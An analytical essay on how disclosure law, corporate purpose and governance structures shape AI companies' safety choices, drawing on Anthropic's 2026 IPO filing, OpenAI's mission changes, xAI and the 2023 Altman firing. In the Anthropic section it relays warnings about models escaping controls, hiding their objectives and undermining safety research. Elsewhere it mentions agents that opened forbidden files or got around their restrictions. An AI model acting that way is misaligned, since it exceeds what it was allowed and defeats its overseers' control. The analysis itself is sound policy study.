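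The rule about past events may be more useful to a safety team than the duty to list risks, because it gives the company's lawyers a reason to ask what has already gone wrong. Ignorance is a poor defence for a company under the 1933 Act, since buyers don't have to prove intent. After the company is listed, ignorance protects it better, because shareholders who sue over an annual or quarterly report usually have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The legal pressure to look for incidents is therefore strongest before the first sale of shares.

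### Puffery and claims that investors can check

Vague statements also protect a company. Courts usually dismiss claims based on "puffery," meaning statements so general that no reasonable investor would rely on them, such as "We take safety seriously." In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer after regulators found serious failures in its Medicare business. Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules, but a federal appeals court considered this too generic to mislead anyone.

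Precise safety claims carry more legal risk than vague ones. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that its accident rate was better than the industry average, and shareholders sued, alleging that its figures were false. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2012, and the parties settled for $265 million.

The best-known cases over false AI claims have also depended on facts that someone could check. In 2024 the SEC fined the investment adviser Delphia $225,000 for claiming that its AI used clients' data to choose investments when it did not. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he told investors AI was completing customers' purchases when contract workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand. Both cases concerned what the technology could do, but the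 same reasoning would apply to a false claim that outside experts test every model before release.

A safety team would like the company to say specifically what testing it does, because investors could then sue if the testing stopped and the company kept claiming to do it. The company's lawyers have an incentive to prefer "We are committed to rigorous testing," which sounds almost as good and is much harder to disprove.

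Anthropic's founders wrote to prospective shareholders that the company is "a deeply values-driven organization", which a court would almost certainly treat as puffery. A figure for safety spending could be proved false, but the draft filing that Reuters reviewed in September did not give one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Earlier that month, the company had said that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. That claim is also specific enough to be false, but an investor can infer little from it about the rest of the year.

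### Four dangers in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, by Mills' account. Meta's had 15,600 words when it went public, but those of the quantum-computing company Quantinuum had 50,400, so length is a poor guide to how dangerous a company considers its technology. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 93 of 335 pages. SEC rules require a summary of no more than two pages when the risk factors exceed 15 pages.

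Anthropic warned investors about loss of control, among other dangers, saying that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also said that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In a passage that Ortutay quotes, it said this "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and damage the business. Of these consequences, only "safety incidents" could refer to people getting hurt. An investor convinced by the passage would want better safeguards, but might be almost as satisfied with a lenient regulator, since that would also reduce the risk to the business.

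Another danger is that Anthropic could no longer know what is happening inside its own company. Nolan quotes the company as saying that Claude writes "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could undermine that work or help produce models that escape Anthropic's controls. The company added that it might become less able to measure alignment as models get better at hiding their objectives.

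Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, points to a related passage about flaws that pass from one version of Claude to the next and compound in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage such risks could harm "our ability to deploy the most advanced, capable, and useful AI models". A safety researcher who suspected that a model had inherited hidden flaws would want the company not to deploy it, but in the prospectus, the loss is being unable to deploy it. The translation keeps the danger but changes what counts as a bad outcome, so it fails the same-action test.

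Anthropic also faces commercial pressure to automate research. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. An investor who believed both warnings would conclude that automating research could be dangerous, but that the company could be ruined without it.

The misuse passages keep more of the original concern. ABC News quotes Anthropic's statement that its most capable models have shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. The company also wrote that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that harm society. These sentences describe harm to the public directly, though they appear in a section about what could reduce the value of the shares.

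Anthropic also told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Uninsured losses would hurt victims as well as shareholders, but only shareholders can respond to the warning by demanding a lower share price.

### Safety as an expense

Anthropic's filing gives mixed support to the business case for safety. According to the Straits Times, the company wrote in its September draft that it believed "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. It also said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that it had to divide limited funds among safety, computing power and expensive staff.

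Disclosure law treats opinions differently from facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Anthropic's warning about unclear returns protects it from a shareholder who later complains that safety was unprofitable. A sceptical finance director can also quote the warning when the safety team asks for more money.

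The same draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier of AI. The safety team's three-month delay would interrupt that cadence. To an investor, the delay is therefore also a risk, and it is easier to estimate than the danger it would prevent.

### A statement for everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic's prospectus treats catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents as possible costs to Anthropic, and does not count the harm its products could do to other people. The passages on misuse are a partial exception, but his description fits most of what the press has quoted from the filing.

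A prospectus exists to inform people who might buy shares. Direct Message News complains that these investors can choose whether to accept the risk, while everyone else cannot. Chakravorti proposes keeping the prospectus as it is and adding a second document, which he calls a "Public Risk Statement".

Chakravorti would base a public statement on a register of AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Its 103 entries record how severe each risk is, who bore the consequences and whether a remedy exists. The register covers people's tendency to rely too much on AI and lose their own skills. Chakravorti says the prospectus mentions overreliance once and never mentions the loss of skills. The statement would have to explain who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

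This would give the public information that investors have little reason to demand, but someone would have to decide which harms to attribute to which company. Chakravorti's examples include someone in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. Neither case involved an Anthropic product. If the statement covered AI in general, each company could describe harm it didn't cause, but limiting it to the company's own products would leave out harm that nobody could trace to them.

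Enforcement would be harder still. Share buyers can sue over a misleading prospectus because Congress gave them that right and because a fall in the share price measures their loss. The person in the Netherlands has no comparable claim over a missing paragraph. Anthropic already has to report periodically on its public benefit. But companies could fill a risk statement with puffery unless legislators gave somebody the power to challenge false or incomplete ones.

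Chakravorti also makes a business case for his proposal. He argues that costs to outsiders eventually matter to investors, in part because AI's productivity gains look smaller once someone counts the cost of checking its work. This is a good argument about overreliance, since customers who have to check everything will pay less for Claude. It is a weaker argument for investors to care about the Kenyan worker, whose distress may never affect a share price.

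### Whether Anthropic played down the danger

Chakravorti thinks the filing describes the wrong people's losses, while Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment failures as ordinary technical problems, and understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The sentence that made the headlines supports him on the first point. As quoted by ABC News, it begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers failed to use appropriate safeguards. Anthropic told investors that some people were worried, but did not say in that sentence whether its directors agreed or how likely they thought the outcome was.

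Amodei has been more direct elsewhere. In September, according to Ortutay, he warned that an AI system might be able to take over the whole internet in six to twelve months by directing a swarm of agents. Someone who read only the sentence in the filing might think that researchers disagree about existential risk, without learning that the chief executive puts its probability at 10% or more.

Mills takes a kinder view, calling the filing "an unusually candid warning" and Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. The State of AI, a newsletter that discussed the prospectus about three weeks before it became public, argued that talk of existential risk would have more serious consequences in a formal filing. It said that such talk had for years helped Anthropic stand out as the careful company, but now its officers and directors would have to sign a statement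 of the risks, and large banks would have to vouch for it.

Signing a prospectus makes a false statement riskier, but mostly when the statement understates a danger. Shareholders sue when a company has hidden or downplayed a danger, but they have little to sue over if it warned of a disaster that never came. A general warning about extinction is therefore an easy form of legal protection, available to careless and careful companies alike.

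The law doesn't fully explain Anthropic's disclosures, because other AI companies face the same rules and have disclosed less. Anthropic's lawyers could probably have omitted the word "existential" without much legal risk, so its inclusion is some evidence that the company wanted investors to see it. The details of the four models' break-ins are better evidence that the company was candid about actual conduct, even if it had legal reasons to disclose them. Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, since Anthropic told investors more than any previous company had, but less than its chief executive had said in public.

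### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. Its prospectus had about 38 pages of risk factors, covering rockets and satellites as well as AI. The most widely reported AI warnings concerned Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people had used to make sexualised images of real women and children.

SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy Mode" brought "heightened risks, including reputational harm", explicit content and misinformation, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). The company also listed the AI laws of the EU, California and New York as risks. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reported that by December 2025 it had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could come from complaints about the images that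 harmed women.

Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that SpaceX also warned that official inquiries could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". Those last words serve the same legal purpose as Anthropic's admission about its safeguards. They also show a strength of disclosure rules. Musk's companies had little commercial reason to remind investors about blocked products, but once a country had blocked Grok, calling the risk hypothetical would have been dangerous.

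Four days after SpaceX's shares began trading, the shareholder group SOC Investment wrote to the SEC that the company had left important facts about xAI out of its IPO filing. One was the departure of xAI's co-founders after the takeover, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The loss of senior technical staff could matter to safety, but the group argued that investors needed the information to value the company.

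OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft S-1 in June 2026 and said it had not decided when to go public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The SEC lets companies keep a draft private while its staff review it, but companies must publish it at least 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors. No public version had appeared by early December, so outsiders could not compare OpenAI's account of its runaway agents with Anthropic's account of its own.

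### How investors responded

Analysts and investors seemed to worry little about the gravest dangers. In June Rolfes listed the gaps that Anthropic's prospectus needed to fill before investors could justify its valuation. These included profit margins, revenue sources, computing costs and governance, but none concerned model safety. When a reporter asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, answered "No", according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026).

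Some investors considered the danger good for business. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Axios that if AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. On this view, a warning meant to support caution becomes a reason to invest in faster development. The investor Paul Kedrosky said others worried that talk of doom might lead the White House to take a stake in AI companies and dilute existing shareholders.

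Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but raised the price to $83 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. They finished 17% above the offer price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The brokerage Needham recommended buying the shares and set a price target of $150 (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026).

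These prices don't show that investors thought the warnings were false. Demand for the shares depended mostly on Anthropic's growth. The public had also known about the warnings since September, so any effect they had on the price probably came earlier. Investors who believed the warnings could also have had good reason to ignore them. If AI destroyed civilisation, someone who owned shares in a supermarket would lose everything too, so the risk is no reason to buy supermarket shares instead. The expected loss of $8.30 a share in the earlier example wouldn't affect which shares an investor chose.

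Smaller accidents are different because they can hurt one company's shares without affecting others. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, told Axios that he worried far less about the end of humanity than about operational and security failures. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after it released a faulty software update. An AI agent that opens customers' payroll files could do similar damage to its developer, and a safety team could describe that risk to Malek without changing its message much.

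## Mission statements and corporate purpose

A safety team can argue from the company's stated purpose as well as from losses to shareholders. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", so a team there can tell the board that a precaution serves that purpose. Mayer and colleagues found that moral arguments influenced managers most when employees tied them to the organisation's own mission.

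The legal force of a company's purpose depends on which document contains it. A mission statement on a website usually binds nobody, and a chief executive can rewrite it quickly. A purpose in the corporate charter, the founding document that a company files with the state, binds directors, and changing it normally requires board approval and a stockholder vote. Even a purpose in the charter may have little effect unless somebody has the right to sue over it and a judge could tell when the directors had violated it.

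The "OpenAI Charter" is a page of principles on the company's website, not its corporate charter. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the page includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can) before OpenAI does, and to help that project instead. A director who relied on that promise in 2018 would have had no obvious way to make the company keep it.

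### What a company is for

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic account of corporate purpose in a 1970 article for the New York Times Magazine. He saw an executive as the shareholders' employee, who should run the business as they wish. He thought this generally meant making as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". In his view, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interests justify is taxing shareholders and deciding how to spend the proceeds.

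By this reasoning, the board in the first section's worked example should refuse to spend $2 billion a year to halve the risk of a $10 trillion disaster, because the measure would save shareholders at most $0.9 billion. Legislators could require the measure if the public wanted it, and shareholders who worried about the victims could donate their dividends.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree that many companies should serve their shareholders, but deny that shareholders care only about money. They suggest that someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage would want a company they own to do the same. Friedman's answer is that companies should make money and let shareholders spend it on such causes themselves. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, since a shareholder can give money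 away as easily as a company can, but argue that it works badly when the harm is inseparable from the product. Their example is Walmart selling the high-capacity magazines used in mass shootings. Shareholders who donate the profits to gun control may achieve less than the company would by not selling the magazines.

In their mathematical model, each shareholder gives harm to other people a weight between 0 (it doesn't matter) and 1 (it matters as much as the shareholder's own money). The shareholder votes for the careful option if

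weight > profit given up ÷ harm prevented.

Suppose a company can make $150 and cause $60 of pollution damage, or make $100 and cause none. Shareholders must give up $50 of profit to prevent $60 of harm, so a shareholder votes for the clean option only if they count each dollar of harm as more than 5/6 of a dollar of profit.

The same formula gives a very different answer for the disaster measure, which would cost shareholders $1.1 billion a year after their own savings and spare everyone else an expected $9.1 billion. Shareholders who weigh strangers' losses at more than about 12% of their own should vote for it. If the disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, the required weight drops to about 1%. Unlike the business case, this argument keeps getting stronger as the harm grows, so it passes the scale test.

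Friedman's division of labour, in which companies make money and shareholders fund good causes, works only if shareholders can pay to reverse the harm a company does. No donation can reverse a pandemic, so irreversible harm supports Hart and Zingales's case against him. But their model measures damage in money, and any finite price for the end of civilisation looks arbitrary. If the price were infinite, a shareholder who cared even slightly about strangers would vote against every activity that added to the risk, however small the addition. The model shows that shareholders may want more safety than profit alone would justify, but not how much more.

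Shareholders who agree about ethics could also disagree about the facts. Someone who thinks the measure cuts the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 1,000, would expect it to cost $2 billion and prevent $1 billion of harm. They would vote against it even if they valued strangers' losses as highly as their own. Hart and Zingales propose shareholder votes for matters of individual preference, not managerial expertise. That covers how much to sacrifice for strangers, but most shareholders can't judge the technical question of whether an agent can escape its controls.

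Hart and Zingales also ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad that others would do anyway, but say that a full analysis is beyond their paper. The question matters a great deal to AI companies because a careful company that loses its market to a careless one may prevent no harm by its sacrifice. Anthropic relied on a similar argument in February 2026 when it stopped promising to pause regardless of what other developers did.

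### Whether executives would use the freedom

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) reject "stakeholderism", the view that corporate leaders should have discretion to weigh the interests of employees, customers and society alongside those of shareholders. Executives' pay and jobs depend mostly on shareholders, so Bebchuk and Tallarita expect executives to use that discretion to benefit shareholders and themselves.

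Bebchuk and Tallarita tested this on sales of companies to private equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider groups other than shareholders. The directors negotiated good prices for shareholders and often secured benefits for executives, but obtained little protection for employees. Bebchuk and Tallarita also examined a 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, in which more than 180 of them committed to serving all stakeholders. Of the 48 companies that answered their inquiry, only one said its board had approved the commitment. The executives may have felt no need to ask their boards because they thought their companies already served all stakeholders, but in that case too the statement changed very little.

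By their argument, the board would refuse the $2 billion measure whatever was in its mission statement. They add that such promises can do harm by making legislation look unnecessary, so a safety team that accepted their view would focus on getting a law passed. Their evidence fits an established company with professional managers better than one whose founders chose the mission themselves. Anthropic risked revenue when it refused to drop its restrictions for the Pentagon, which a purely decorative purpose wouldn't explain. But the company's leaders wanted to refuse, so the episode doesn't show that its purpose would restrain leaders who felt differently.

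The law firm Wachtell Lipton, which had published several papers urging companies to stop putting shareholders first, replied to Bebchuk in *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020). The firm advises corporate boards, and its founder Martin Lipton invented the "poison pill", which protects directors from hostile takeovers. The firm's clients gain from having more discretion, whether or not they use it to benefit anyone else.

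The finance professor Alex Edmans offers a defence that depends less on trusting executives. In *Grow the Pie* (2020), he argues that companies that set out to create value for society often end up more profitable than those that pursue profit directly, because many of the benefits are impossible to forecast. His best-known evidence is that the shares of the hundred best American companies to work for beat those of their peers by 2.3 to 3.8 percentage points a year from 1984 to 2011. Edmans would have a board ask whether spending creates more value than it costs, whether the company is better placed than others to do it, and whether the people it helps matter to the business or its purpose.

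The disaster measure does well by those standards. It yields about $5 of expected benefit per dollar, and nobody is better placed than the developer to fix its own model. But the evidence about employees doesn't carry over easily. Satisfied employees stay longer and may work harder, while people who escape a disaster don't know that the company protected them. The British research on fines found no reputational loss when companies harmed people they didn't do business with, which suggests that helping such people also earns little. Edmans therefore gives directors a good reason to approve the measure, but they should not expect it to pay for itself.

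### What directors of an ordinary company can admit

Delaware law lets ordinary companies act on a social purpose as long as directors connect it to shareholders' interests. The leading case concerned Craigslist, a classified ads website that Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster ran largely as a free public service. They owned most of the shares and eBay owned the rest. Newmark and Buckmaster feared that after their deaths eBay would buy control from their heirs and try to make much more money from the site, so they adopted a poison pill to prevent it, and eBay sued.

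In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled largely for eBay, a minority stockholder in craigslist, against Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled the company. The judge admired the two men's wish to serve communities. But he said that because they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

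The judge also said that the court wouldn't normally question directors who gave to charity, raised wages or protected a company's culture, if they rationally believed that stockholders would eventually benefit. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because they openly rejected that goal and had made no informed comparison of other strategies. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* argues that the ruling may leave room for a social mission even if the law requires companies to maximise shareholder value. This reading is reasonable for safety spending, because courts examine poison pills more strictly than ordinary budget decisions.

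However, the case gives directors an incentive to record a shareholder benefit even when it isn't their main reason. Suppose an ordinary company's board worries that the agent that opened forbidden files might injure strangers, so it delays the agent but records in the minutes only that the delay will reassure customers. If a survey next month finds that customers don't mind, executives can cite the minutes when they ask the board to end the delay, and a new director who reads the minutes won't learn about the risk to strangers.

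### What a public benefit corporation changes

When directors of a public benefit corporation make a decision to prevent harm to outsiders, they can record that as their reason, because such harm is one of the considerations they must balance. The Delaware Code doesn't rank these considerations or set a rule for trading one against another.

A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A reasonable person could approve the $2 billion measure because it prevents $10 billion of expected harm. Another could reject it because the estimate is uncertain and a competitor might take the company's customers. The statute therefore protects the board either way.

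It also limits directors' liability for getting the balance wrong. Unless the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance properly doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest, so the charter can excuse that director from paying damages. Owning shares doesn't by itself create a conflict in balancing decisions, so a director with a fortune in company stock can vote against an expensive delay and still count as disinterested.

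People outside the company can't sue over the balance, since directors owe them no duty under these provisions. Stockholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which most individuals can't afford but a pension fund easily can. OpenAI has no listed shares, so plaintiffs there would need the full 2%. Not For Private Gain estimates that the 26% stake OpenAI's nonprofit received in the restructuring is worth close to $200 billion, which would make 2% worth roughly $15 billion.

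A stockholder could also use the same right to challenge a safety measure, by arguing that the board gave too much weight to the public and too little to investors. Someone with $2 million in a company's shares may well prefer that suit to one demanding slower releases. The requirement that directors make informed decisions is more helpful to safety staff. Directors who refuse to read evidence the safety team gives them lose the statute's protection.

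### What Anthropic has to report

A Delaware public benefit corporation must tell its stockholders at least every two years how well it is promoting its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards it has chosen for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of the company's success. A company can commit itself in its charter or bylaws to publishing the statement or using an outside standard, but Delaware requires neither.

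Anthropic's directors therefore largely decide what its report measures. They could count the safety papers its researchers publish, a number that would probably rise as the company grew. Or they could count how often its agents got around their restrictions and how many days each repair took. A safety team would learn much more from the second set, and so would a stockholder deciding whether the company had neglected its purpose. Now that the public can buy Anthropic's shares, the company has to provide each statement to so many people that it would be hard to keep one private, even without a duty to publish.

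Anthropic's stated purpose gives its directors little guidance on what counts as serving it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared versions of the company's charter that a researcher had obtained from Delaware. The 2021 version refers to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions, up to 2024, use the phrase "long term benefit". Both wordings commit the company to developing advanced AI responsibly. One director could conclude that a responsible company delays an AI agent it has doubts about, and another that humanity benefits most if a careful developer stays ahead.

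### The loss of "safely" from OpenAI's tax filings

OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission in its annual tax return, and tax officials can use the description when judging whether the nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Change in the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: help the world build "safe AI technology", free of any need to make a financial return, and share plans openly |
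| 2018 | Drops the promise of openness |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Says that OpenAI will itself develop and "responsibly deploy" safe AI |
| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cuts everything to one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The mission statement in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 still contained the word "safely". The shorter statement in its *Form 990* (2025), the filing for 2024, dropped that word and the statement that OpenAI was unconstrained by a need to make a financial return. Sam Altman signed the form in November 2025, three weeks after the company agreed the terms of its restructuring with California. "Safely" first appeared in the 2022 filing, though earlier versions spoke of "safe AI". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times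 in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) incorrectly reported that every filing before the 2024 one had included "safely".

Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed that OpenAI had reworded its mission statement and wrote about it in The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. According to Gioino, Ebrahim wrote that the company was putting profits ahead of safety, and that its boards would be hard to hold to account without an explicit reference to safety. OpenAI has said that the rewording did not change its goal of benefiting humanity.

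OpenAI has a fair point about the dates. The one-sentence mission was already in the OpenAI Charter in 2018, so the company didn't invent it for the restructuring. For several years, OpenAI used a longer mission in its tax returns and a shorter one on its website. Removing the word from a tax form is therefore weak evidence that priorities had changed.

More importantly, OpenAI's restructuring changed its directors' duties. The agreement governing its commercial arm had put the charitable mission ahead of everything else, as Not For Private Gain explained in an earlier letter. Directors of the new public benefit corporation only have to balance the mission against other interests, except on safety and security, where they must still consider only the mission.

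Ebrahim's concern is more serious for that exception. A director who may consider only whether AGI benefits humanity can't cite profit as a reason to release a risky model. But the director could sincerely argue that an early release would speed up medical research and benefit humanity more than a three-month delay would. A mission that mentioned safety would have made that argument harder to win.

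### Who can hold OpenAI to its purpose

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the exception some legal force. OpenAI agreed to put the exception in the new company's corporate charter, publish the OpenAI Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission, and report publicly on its progress at least once a year. A San Francisco court decides disputes over these terms, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Attorney General can therefore seek to enforce OpenAI's purpose on the public's behalf without owning shares.

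California Attorney General Bonta hasn't relied on that agreement in his suit over the Hugging Face attack. The laws cited in his complaint let him seek civil penalties without proving what OpenAI's directors were thinking about. Proving that a board secretly considered profit would be difficult, since the minutes are unlikely to mention it.

He would also have to show that the decision was about safety. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". Deciding whether to release an agent that breaks its restrictions is plainly about safety. Giving the safety team more computing power is a less clear case, because the company could call that a budget decision, and directors could then weigh profit again.

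A company that knows it may have to answer for a commitment has a reason to promise less. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework describes how the company decides whether a model is safe to release, and calls for stopping development of a model that reaches certain critical abilities. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. California can penalize the company for violating this one. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer document omits the commitment to stop development, mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to others, and says only that the company "may" seek outside input, where the older one commits it to working with outsiders. OpenAI's stronger promises are therefore in the document that is harder to enforce, though it may keep the promises in both.

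### How xAI dropped its purpose

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the same legal form. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required an outside assessment and a public report every year.

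xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, about a year after its founding. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that state records and a CNBC report revealed the change. A Dailymotion summary of the CNBC report adds that xAI never published the expected impact reports, and that Musk's lawyer was still calling it a benefit corporation in court filings in May 2025. If the lawyer could miss the change for a year, the status had probably played little part in the company's decisions.

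The Grok image scandal followed about a year and a half later. There is no evidence that the old status would have prevented it, since xAI's directors could have weighed the victims' interests against the company's growth and made the same decisions. But the status would at least have required xAI to report each year on its effect on society, and readers could have seen if it left out the images.

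OpenAI's agreement with California makes it harder for the company to change its mission quietly. The company needs its nonprofit's written approval to change the mission in its corporate charter, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting. That gives officials and journalists time to object before the change takes effect. These rules protect the mission's wording, but that wording leaves the directors a great deal of freedom.

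### Permission and obligation

Critics of purpose language usually say that it permits a company to spend money on safety without requiring it to. This is true of a mission statement on a website and nearly true of Delaware's public benefit law, under which a board can accept or reject almost any expensive precaution after reading the evidence. The permission also adds less than it seems to, because the business judgment rule already protects the board of an ordinary corporation if it can name some benefit to shareholders.

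Permission still helps directors who want to act but fear that investors will object. They can record the danger itself in the minutes as their reason, and that reason still holds if customers lose interest or a bill fails. A director who takes "the long-term benefit of humanity" seriously should also want to spend more to prevent a disaster ten times as large, whereas liability adds no incentive to do so if the smaller disaster would already bankrupt the company. But this reasoning affects only directors who already care about the purpose, and an indifferent director can cite the same words in favour of speed.

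A company would have to promise something specific to turn permission into an obligation. For example, its charter could say that it won't release an agent until an outside tester confirms that the agent stays within its file permissions. A judge could tell whether the company had kept this promise. But the clause wouldn't cover an agent that stayed within its permissions and persuaded an employee to open the files. The company might also need a stockholder vote to update the clause. Hart and Zingales doubted in 2017 that founders could write a charter for circumstances they couldn't foresee, and AI changes faster than most businesses.

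OpenAI's agreement with California avoids some of this difficulty by giving a committee the authority to decide each case. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony is better evidence than a mission statement that a company's purpose can affect its releases, though the public doesn't know what the committee was worried about or how long the delays lasted. Executives might resist more strongly if a delay meant losing a major product.

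## Voting power: boards and trusts that can refuse investors

Kolter's committee could delay OpenAI's models without first persuading the company's investors. Most safety arguments have to be put in financial terms because investors choose the people who decide. If the decision-makers don't answer to investors, a safety team can tell them that an agent might hurt people without adding what the injuries would cost the company. Some AI companies have therefore given voting power to people with no financial stake, or to founders who promise to put the mission first.

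A board or trust needs more than votes. Suppose its members want a three-month delay for the agent that opened forbidden files, and the chief executive objects. They have to know about the fault, and they will usually depend on executives to tell them. They need a reason they can give in public, because staff, customers and officials will ask for one. Enough employees have to stay to repair the agent, since nobody else can. The company also needs money to cover the lost sales, and an investor without a vote can still refuse to provide it.

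### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board was formally more independent of investors than the board of almost any company its size. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The six directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders who held no shares in the business: Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher.

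On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with the company's safety practices or finances. Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board instead hired an interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and within hours Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI group there. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the firing.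 Altman got his job back four days after losing it. D'Angelo stayed on the board, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

Many employees threatened to leave because they were loyal to Altman or thought the board had acted recklessly. Employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. If the directors had held out, the same researchers might have built the same technology at an ordinary corporation, and the nonprofit would have had almost nobody to carry out its mission.

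Toner gave a fuller explanation in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. That month she and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that companies like OpenAI could not be trusted to govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

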